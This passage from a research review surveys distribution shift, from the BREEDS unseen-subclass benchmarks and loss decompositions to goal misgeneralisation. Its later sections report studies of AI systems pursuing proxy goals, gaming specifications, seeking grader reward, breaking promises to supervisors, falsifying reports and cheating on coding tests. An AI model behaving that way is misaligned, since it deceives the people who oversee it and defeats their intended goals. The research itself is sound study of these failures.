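|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47% | 76.6% |

These target scores are far above chance, which is about 6% for Living-17 and 4% for Non-living-26. The networks extended their categories to unseen subclasses, but much less reliably than to new photographs of familiar subclasses. Networks with higher source accuracy also tended to keep a larger fraction of that accuracy on the target half. The size of the drop varied widely between superclasses, and Santurkar and colleagues could not say whether some superclasses were broader or the models were more sensitive to changes in them.

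They then tried several existing training methods for making models less sensitive to altered images. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Other methods hide random blocks of each image, add random noise, or repaint the images in different styles so that texture becomes a poor guide to the category. Adversarial training and hiding blocks sometimes helped, but never raised relative accuracy by more than a few points. Adding noise and repainting made performance worse. With noise, a smaller network's target accuracy on Entity-30 fell from 50% to 36%.

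Relative accuracy, the ratio of target accuracy to source accuracy, makes some of these gains look larger than they were. Mild adversarial training raised ResNet-50's relative accuracy on Entity-13 from 68.3% to 70.1%, but target accuracy rose by only half a point, and most of the increase came from a fall in source accuracy. A model that guessed at random on both the source and target data would have a relative accuracy of 100%.

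### Features and boundaries

The earlier layers of an image network convert a photograph into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each superclass and picks the superclass with the highest total. The weights therefore set the model's boundary between "dog" and "wolf". If the features did not distinguish papillons from Persian cats, no choice of weights could separate the two.

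On Living-17, retraining the last layer raised target accuracy from 58.2% to 86.0%, which closed about four-fifths of the gap to source accuracy. The features therefore already contained much of the information needed to classify the new animals, but the original last layer had put the boundaries in the wrong places for these animals. Networks trained entirely on the target half did even better, so the features were not fully adequate.

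Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Santurkar and colleagues replaced the random splits with easy ones, whose target subclasses were close to the source subclasses in the hierarchy, and hard ones, whose target subclasses were far from them. Target accuracy was much lower for the hard splits, but after last-layer retraining it was similar for all the splits. So the hard splits seem to have affected the position of the boundaries much more than the quality of the features.

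But last-layer retraining uses the labels that the original test withholds. It shows what the features make possible once those labels are available, but gives little evidence about what the original model's "dog" category covered. The new weights also had to work only for the target half. They might separate papillons from Persian cats but no longer separate bloodhounds from tiger cats, so the recovery does not prove that any single boundary would fit all the dogs.

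A high score after retraining also does not show that the features are the intended ones. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each subgroup, on the theory that ordinary training has already produced good enough features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it could improve accuracy on the worst subgroup but remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

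### Whether failure means the model learned the wrong category

A model that calls a papillon a cat has not learned the intended category, but its rule may still fit every training label, as the rule "insults and threats" did on the forum.

Suppose a learner can tell all 68 subclasses of Living-17 apart perfectly. The training labels give the superclass of only 34 of them. Each of the other 34 could belong to any of the 17 superclasses, so 17³⁴ rules, or more than 10⁴¹, are consistent with those labels. Only one of these rules scores 100% on the target half. To do well, a learner must already tend to group things roughly as the hierarchy does, for example by placing an unfamiliar animal with the ones it most resembles.

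BREEDS therefore measures how well a learner's judgments of similarity match one particular hierarchy. Santurkar and colleagues chose to group objects by appearance instead of function, which favours learners that rely on visual resemblance. A learner that grouped umbrellas with roofs because both keep off rain would do badly, though its grouping is defensible. Many categories outside image recognition depend on function or effect. Insults and published home addresses, for example, both count as harassment but have little wording in common.

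If the training labels don't specify how the classes nest inside one another, giving networks that information should help, and it does help a little. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) describes networks that receive this information. On the target half of Living-17, they were about 1.7 to 3.5% more accurate than the comparison networks, and they also did better on two other sets of unseen subclasses.

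Some of the published splits are hard to defend under any ordinary definition. In Entity-30, the model learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the test uses buckeyes, acorns and two classes called "corn" and "ear". An acorn is a fruit in botany but not in everyday speech, and the botanical definition also covers cucumbers, which Entity-30 counts as vegetables. The target half of "footwear" includes knee pads, and its source half includes the maillot, a kind of swimsuit. A model that doesn't classify these items as footwear may have learned a more accurate category than the benchmark's.

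Success can be just as ambiguous. In Entity-30, the source half of "carnivore" is three dog breeds and the black-footed ferret, and the target half is four other dog breeds. A model that learned "dog" and memorised the ferret as an exception could classify every target photograph correctly without learning anything about carnivores in general.

### Models that have already seen the missing breeds

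Later models score much higher on BREEDS, but most of them were first pretrained on a large general dataset. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. These included photographs of the target subclasses, such as papillons, so the network had already been trained on unlabeled photographs of them. *RLSbench* (2023) also departs from the original test by using all four BREEDS tasks for domain adaptation, in which a learner may use examples from the target distribution to adjust to it.

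Kumar and colleagues then used only source labels to teach the network the superclasses, either by linear probing, which trains a new last layer and leaves the features unchanged, or by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network. Linear probing reached 82.2% on the target half of Living-17, compared with 58.2% for a network trained from scratch. The network trained from scratch reached a similar level, 86.0%, after last-layer retraining with target labels. So with better features, source labels alone can put the boundaries in nearly the right places.

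Fine-tuning gave slightly higher source accuracy than linear probing but lower target accuracy (77.8%). Kumar and colleagues explain this with a simplified network whose output is vᵀBx, where x is the input, B converts it into features and v is the last layer. Each training step changes B only along directions present in the training inputs. If an input u is at right angles to all of them, its features Bu never change. But v adapts to the changed features of the training inputs, so it becomes a poor fit for the unchanged features of u.

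Measurements on the real network give this theory some support. Fine-tuning on Living-17 moved the features of source photographs further than those of target photographs, as predicted, but only by about 13%. More convincingly, when Kumar and colleagues trained the last layer first and then fine-tuned the whole network, the features moved far less and target accuracy rose to 82.6%. The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretraining. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the target half and linear probing scored 66%.

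CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and accompanying text from the web, can classify photographs "zero-shot", without training on the task, by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (Wang, Liu and Kong, 2025) tested CLIP zero-shot and after fine-tuning on a few labelled source photographs per category. It also tested SWAT, a method that adds images retrieved from the web. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) fine-tuned CLIP on Entity-30. Each cell of the table gives source accuracy, then target accuracy.

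| Model | Reported by | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from scratch | Santurkar and colleagues | 92.4% / 58.2% | 89.3% / 51.2% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, linear probing | Kumar and colleagues | 96.5% / 82.2% | 90.6% / 63.2% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Kumar and colleagues | 97.1% / 77.8% | 93.6% / 60.7% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | Wang and colleagues | 89.8% / 93.7% | 70.2% / 70.3% |
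| CLIP, fine-tuned on a few photographs | Wang and colleagues | 92.7% / 94.0% | 81.9% / 75.6% |
| CLIP with SWAT | Wang and colleagues | 96.9% / 89.1% | 92.8% / 69.4% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | Zhu and colleagues | – | 96.9% / 68.2% |

CLIP was not trained on either half, and its zero-shot scores were no lower on the target half than on the source half. The drop in the original experiments therefore probably came from training on the source half, not from unusually difficult target photographs.

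They also show that a gap between source and target accuracy can appear even when target accuracy does not fall. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on Entity-30 was 68.3% on the source half and 68.2% on the target half. Fine-tuning raised source accuracy to 96.9% and left target accuracy unchanged. Relative accuracy therefore fell from 100% to 70%, although the model had become no worse at recognising the target subclasses. Zhu and colleagues' method, which weights the original and fine-tuned models differently for each photograph, reached 72.9% on the target half.

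The zero-shot test measures whether CLIP already classes papillons as dogs, so its 94% on Living-17 is not evidence that a model can learn "dog" from two breeds and extend it to others. CLIP's training data very probably included many photographs of papillons, some with captions calling them dogs. Wang and colleagues note that this data did not overlap with the ImageNet datasets they used, but a model can learn to recognize a breed well without having seen the particular photographs in the test. The test also supplies the category's name, which the original networks never received.

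The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that anyone who uses a pretrained model also brings in its entire pretraining dataset. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) measured this problem for image styles and found that at least 7.9% of a web dataset of about 200 million images were drawings, paintings or other renditions. A model trained on such data has already been trained on many images like the sketches that researchers use as an unfamiliar test. The paper concludes that earlier scores on such tests were very probably inflated. Scores on unseen dog breeds could be inflated in the same way, since the pretraining data may include those breeds.

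Training from scratch avoids this problem. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) does this in its main experiments, and also keeps unseen subtypes out of the data used to choose between models. It measures confidence as well as accuracy. A model should ideally be unsure about a case if its training didn't determine how to classify it, but these models were overconfident on unseen subtypes. Pretraining reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

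### Rare subgroups instead of missing ones

Other benchmarks change how common each subgroup is but keep every subgroup in the training data. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds in images made by pasting pictures of birds onto backgrounds. Most of the training images show water birds over water and land birds over land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

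In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) report that standard networks trained from scratch scored 88.8% on images like those in training but 32.2% on the worst group. Since guessing between two categories would score 50%, the networks must have relied on something misleading, presumably the background. Here, relying on the background does cause errors in training, because a few training images show a water bird over land or a land bird over water. According to Li and colleagues, a network first uses the background to fit most of the images, which leaves little pressure to learn about the birds, and then memorises the exceptions.

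Their alternative is a generative classifier, which learns what images of each category look like and picks the category that makes a new image most probable. On Waterbirds, it has to model the bird as well as the background, and its worst-group accuracy was 79.4%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the same approach raised worst-group accuracy from 53.3% to 61.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.6% to 79.8%.

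Yang and colleagues found such conflicts between worst-group accuracy and other measures in a much larger comparison, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. The algorithms improved reliability under some kinds of subgroup shift but not others. A method that corrects for a rare combination of bird and background may therefore not help with a breed that is missing from the training data.

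## Goals that fit the training data but not the intention, 2021 to 2026

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can do more damage than a classifier that has learned "dog" too narrowly and miscategorises a papillon, because the agent may pursue its goal skilfully. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them for something other than what its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations and contrasted this failure with capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

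### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

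In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" required the same actions, so agents earned the same reward for pursuing either goal. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its score means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin, and their agents did slightly better than that. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They also found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in the level.

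The agent's behaviour fits the goal "go right", but it also fits "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different proxies, so it is not obvious that this agent had a single learned objective.

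The agent may not have learned to recognise the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved performance, but agents that relied on their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, saying that the agent preferred the end of the level to the coin would be misleading.

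### Deciding what counts as the wrong goal

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When tested with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. This is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow things. The training reward fits both goals, much as the training labels in BREEDS fit many different groupings of the unseen animals.

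Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. It compares two probabilities of τ, a record of the agent's actions. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability that an agent with a goal would act this way, averaged over possible goals. The second, p_dev(τ), is the corresponding average over "devices", which react to their current input by fixed rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

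They tried this on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For a path that led straight to the goal's old position, −log p was 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model. A lower number means a better fit, so the test correctly classed this path as goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the device model fitted better, with 69 against 72 for the agent model. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, the evidence for a "go right" goal comes from watching what the agent does.

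Shah and colleagues gave a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. The model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test, but its behaviour must fit a different goal that was also consistent with the training. "Capable" means that a little more tuning or a better prompt would produce the intended behaviour. The model doesn't need to represent a goal explicitly. The table shows three of their examples.

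| Task | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection | Episodes of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Episodes of 200 steps, in which the monsters are often gone after the first 25 | The agent kept collecting shields and got fewer apples |
| Work out expressions such as x + y − 3, asking for unknown values | Ten worked examples in the prompt, each with two unknowns | Expressions with no unknowns | The language model asked questions such as "What's 6?" |
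| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that often shows the right order | A partner that always uses a wrong order | The agent followed the partner and collected penalties |

In the first example, the experimenters only let the episode run longer. In the third, the agent received each penalty as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner.

The training feedback in these examples was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, where the reward itself favours behaviour that the designers don't want. It can be hard to tell which has happened. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggested that its training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the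 intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the feedback itself favoured such answers, and the example is specification gaming.

It was unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the examples to be sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. Shah and colleagues had already said that they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples reveal little about how common it is.

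### How many training levels separate the proxy from the goal

After the 2% result in CoinRun, Abdel Sadek and colleagues defined a type of shift to study how many exceptions an agent needs. They call a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than C. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

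Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no greater than ε, training can stop with this agent. In deployment it can lose more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.5, an agent could be within 0.01 of the best possible average in training and lose more than half the available reward in deployment. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits such an agent, but it does not show that training will produce one.

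Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest instead. Regret is the best reward achievable in a level minus the reward the agent gets, and an adversary searches for the levels that maximize it. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze and runs to the corner, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese away from the corner. An adversary that looked for low rewards might choose impossible levels, but these have no regret because no agent could do better.

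In theory this solves the problem. The agent can see the whole level, so some strategy has zero regret on every level. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible therefore loses at most ε under any mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

The experiments used three mazes and varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to generalise correctly in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1%. The most advanced method could edit levels as well as replay them, and used an exact calculation of the best achievable reward. It was robust in all three mazes at every share tested above zero.

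Such exact calculations are rarely available. A more realistic method estimated the best achievable reward in a level from the highest the agent had ever earned there. This worked badly in the maze where the agent had to collect keys to open chests. High rewards were so rare in the distinguishing levels that the method underestimated their regret, and the level-editing adversary did worse than ordinary training. When α was zero, methods that could only replay levels also had no distinguishing levels to replay.

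All of these methods assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels, but designers who never thought about cheese outside the corner may not have specified a correct reward for those levels.

### Keeping several readings of a goal open

Concept extrapolation is meant to work without any reward in the new situation. The agent forms several hypotheses about what the training reward was for, then either finds out which is right or acts in a way that suits them all. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested one such program, ACE, in *CoinRun*. After normal training, ACE explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording images but no rewards. It compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end of the level and getting the coin.

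A person then looked at one picture typical of each candidate and picked the coin. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and pursued the average of the two goals. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
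| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent probably collected most of its coins by accident, since it barely beat the one that always moved right. The ACE agent also turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

This is weak evidence for a general method. ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes it only in outline, so other researchers cannot tell how it arrived at two such convenient hypotheses. Two of the paper's five authors worked at the company Aligned AI. The only test was CoinRun, where the rival goals were already well known. The ACE agents also practised in levels with randomly placed coins, while the standard agent did not, which may explain some of the gain. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, so readers cannot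 tell how close 71.70% is to the best possible result.

### Changing the standard instead of the scene

Moving a coin changes the inputs but not the intended goal. Such a test can expose a proxy only where the proxy and the goal call for different actions, and someone has to think of those situations. Placing coins randomly did not distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' training methods did not require the proxy to be known in advance, but the experimenters had to know it to build the test levels.

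Changing the scene is particularly unhelpful if the proxy is approval from the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave as intended wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this disposition reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they measured it by changing what a model had learned about what the grader rewards. Their main subjects were four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

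The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because capable models sometimes recognise this as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, so the models could not copy an example.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the research, explains that teaching a model about only one party's preference gives an ambiguous result. Suppose the documents say that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and the model starts to write more of them. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded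 that the leadership must support EU law, and started using comprehensions.

The solution was to train two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't)

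The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both. When averaging over different tasks, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds instead, because a rate already near 0% or 100% cannot move much further.

The experiment used three harmless choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. This required further training 36 copies of each version of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose during the training run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

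The rise might have occurred only because later versions absorbed the documents better. The small changes in the gap between the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would have a gap near zero however well it had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this possibility separately and concluded that it did not adequately explain the rise.

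They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
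| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, and almost all the effect came from the copy that learned the opposite. That copy kept its promises even though the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done whatever the consequences, so its honesty is not evidence that it had adopted its developer's wishes. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

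To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known dispositions. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other tests, it failed to do this for the copy trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame that copy's training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

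Models that the research organisation Redwood Research trained to cheat on coding tests gave stronger evidence. The average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the specific tricks these models had learned.

The o3 result comes from a single training run, and a zero gap in a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't learn from the documents. The method also compares only the authorities that the researchers chose, so, like the permeable wall, it can test only for proxies they already suspect.

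### Requirements held back from training

One response is to test many requirements, including some that the developers did not use in training. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes a mathematical framework for this, representing the designers' intention as a large family of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of situations and maximum acceptable loss. The paper calls these requirements "proxies" because each captures only part of the intention. The question is how many of the other proxies a model would violate after training on some of them.

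A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for collisions in rare emergencies. Each has its own limit, so better imitation can't make up for more collisions. Rare situations also don't have to be given a small weight. In the maze experiments, an agent could ignore the cheese because the levels that exposed the error made up so little of the average. If those levels had their own requirement, the agent would fail it.

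The paper also calculates how much testing is necessary. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and developers want to catch any model that exceeds the limit by more than γ on over a fraction ε of all requirements. They draw n requirements at random, test each on k new examples, and accept the model only if it passes them all. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a model to at most δ, it is enough to use

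n = 2 log(1/δ)/ε and k = log 2/(2γ²),

both rounded up. With ε and δ at 5% and γ at 0.1, this comes to 120 requirements with 35 examples each, or 4,200 examples in total. The number does not depend on the size of the model, but the developers must fix the model before they draw the requirements.

The paper does not establish how many requirements a model must be trained on before it will satisfy the rest. Its training method gives more weight to requirements that the model still violates, but the method's guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. All the guarantees also depend on which family of requirements people choose. If every requirement for CoinRun concerned enemies, obstacles and speed, and the coin stayed at the end of the level, an agent that only runs to the right could satisfy them all.

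## Measuring how much of a failure comes from a changed labelling rule, 2023 to 2026

When a model begins to fail in ordinary use, its developers often know only that its accuracy has fallen, whereas the experimenters who moved the coin in CoinRun knew what they had changed. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* gives the example of a company that predicted which customers would leave. Its model did much worse on people who joined after a marketing campaign, because the campaign had attracted a different mix of customers and because receiving more promotional emails, which had been associated with leaving, was now associated with staying.

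Giving more weight to old customers who resembled the new ones could correct for the changed mix of customers, but not for the changed meaning of the emails. The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much each cause contributed.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a way to divide a drop in a model's performance by cause. P is the training distribution, and Q is the target distribution, where developers use the model. The loss is the penalty for a prediction, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The conditional risk R_P(x) is the model's average loss on input x when labels follow the training rule, and R_Q(x) is the same average under the target's rule. Both use the same model and input, so any difference between them comes from the labels.

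To average that difference over many inputs, the analyst has to decide how much each input counts. Cai and colleagues use a shared distribution S that favours inputs common in both places. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x under P and Q, then

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

and the change in average loss is

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

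The middle term, the labelling-rule term, compares the two rules on the same mix of inputs. The outer two, the input terms, keep the rule fixed and change the mix. The left term is large if the target has more of the inputs that the model already did badly on in training. The right term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

Imagine that slang becomes more common on the forum in the same month that the forum exempts satire.

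| Kind of message | Share of old messages | Share of new messages | Share in S | Error rate, old rule | Error rate, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 60% | 20% | 37.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Slang | 20% | 60% | 37.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Satire | 20% | 20% | 25% | 10% | 50% |

The overall error rate rises from 10% to 26%. Changing the input mix from the old one to S, while keeping the old labelling rule, raises the error rate from 10% to 13.75%. Switching to the new rule raises it to 23.75%, and changing from S to the new mix raises it to 26%. The rule change therefore accounts for 10 of the 16 points, and the two input changes account for 3.75 and 2.25.

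No real collection of messages has the mix in S, so Cai and colleagues reweight the old and new messages to match it. They train a second classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, then weight each training example by the probability that it came from the target set, and each target example by the probability that it came from the training set. With equal numbers of old and new messages, an old slang message gets a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, while plain messages get 0.25 and satire gets 0.5. Multiplying these weights by the old shares gives slang, plain and satire in the ratio 15:15:10, the mix in S. The method needs some labelled target data, but less than training a new model would.

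The exact split depends on the choice of S. Satire makes up 20% of the messages in both months, so averaging over either month's real messages would give a labelling-rule term of 8 points. Cai and colleagues also consider making s(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which would give 13.3 points here. They found that their qualitative conclusions didn't depend much on the choice of S.

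The labelling-rule term also measures the effect on one model's loss, which can be small even when many labels change. In the earlier 1,000-message test, the classifier that exempted half of the satire scored 95% under both rules, so its labelling-rule term would be zero even though the new definition relabelled 100 messages. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses this limitation of averages by searching for subgroups whose performance fell sharply, then for the variables that explain the fall. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest shift worth reporting.

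Cai and colleagues tried their method on models that used census data to predict whether people had a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or unseen in training. Training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely contained too many young people, the method attributed more of the drop to inputs that were familiar but harder to predict from. Reweighting the existing data was then enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

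### Inputs that do not overlap

If none of the old messages published a home address, p(x) and s(x) are both zero for posts that do. All the errors on those posts are counted in an input term. The result would be the same whether the forum had always prohibited such posts or had only just banned them.

In the BREEDS tests, every target photograph belongs to a subclass missing from training. If no input can occur in both the training and target data, neither S nor the labelling-rule term exists. Santurkar and colleagues fixed the labelling rule themselves, so they did not need to estimate whether it had changed, but nobody could have determined that from the labelled photographs alone. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* proves that more data would not help. For inputs with zero probability in training, any value of P(Y|X) is consistent with the training distribution,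 so the average of P(Y|X) over the target inputs is arbitrary.

A program may still output a number, because the classifier that separates training from target inputs is rarely certain. Each photograph therefore gets a small weight, which the calculation then scales up. The result would depend mostly on the few photographs that were hardest to classify as training or target inputs.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, measure the change in the data instead of its effect on a model. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which splits exactly:

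KL(inputs and labels) = KL(inputs) + KL(labels given inputs)

The method estimates the first two quantities with classifiers, subtracts to get the third, and tests whether each kind of shift is larger than chance would produce. It assumes that every combination of input and label in the target data was possible in the training data. A redrawn boundary can violate this assumption even if the inputs overlap completely. If the old definition always classed the parody as harassment and the new one allows it, the label "acceptable" had zero probability for that input in the training data, and the true divergence is infinite.

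### How often the labelling-rule term dominates

In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues used the decomposition to test which kind of shift hurts model performance more on real tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*). Their testbed, WhyShift, has five datasets. Three use US census data on income, public health insurance and changes of address, and the other two cover taxis and traffic accidents. In most cases, the training and target data come from different places. The experiments covered 22 methods and more than 86,000 model configurations.

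The paper's introduction attributes the accuracy drop mainly to changes in P(Y|X) in 80% of 169 source-target pairs with drops of more than 8 points. In the detailed results, however, the labelling-rule term made up over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and over 60% of it in 70.2%. It therefore made up between 50% and 60% of the drop in 17% of the pairs, where another choice of S might bring it below half.

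The researchers later expanded the paper and retitled it *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its latest revision, from August 2025, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. The abstract still calls changes in P(Y|X) the "most prevalent" kind but gives no percentage, so the 80% figure belongs to the 2023 version. Neither version shows how often labelling rules change in general. The 169 pairs are ones with large drops, and many share a source such as California, so they are not independent.

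WhyShift also challenged the pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Earlier work had found that, across models, accuracy on other data (the target) rises almost linearly with accuracy on data like the training data (the source). Liu and colleagues plotted source against target accuracy for seven source-target pairs. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

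| Task and shift | Accuracy drop, in points | Share due to changed P(Y|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Taxis, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
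| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

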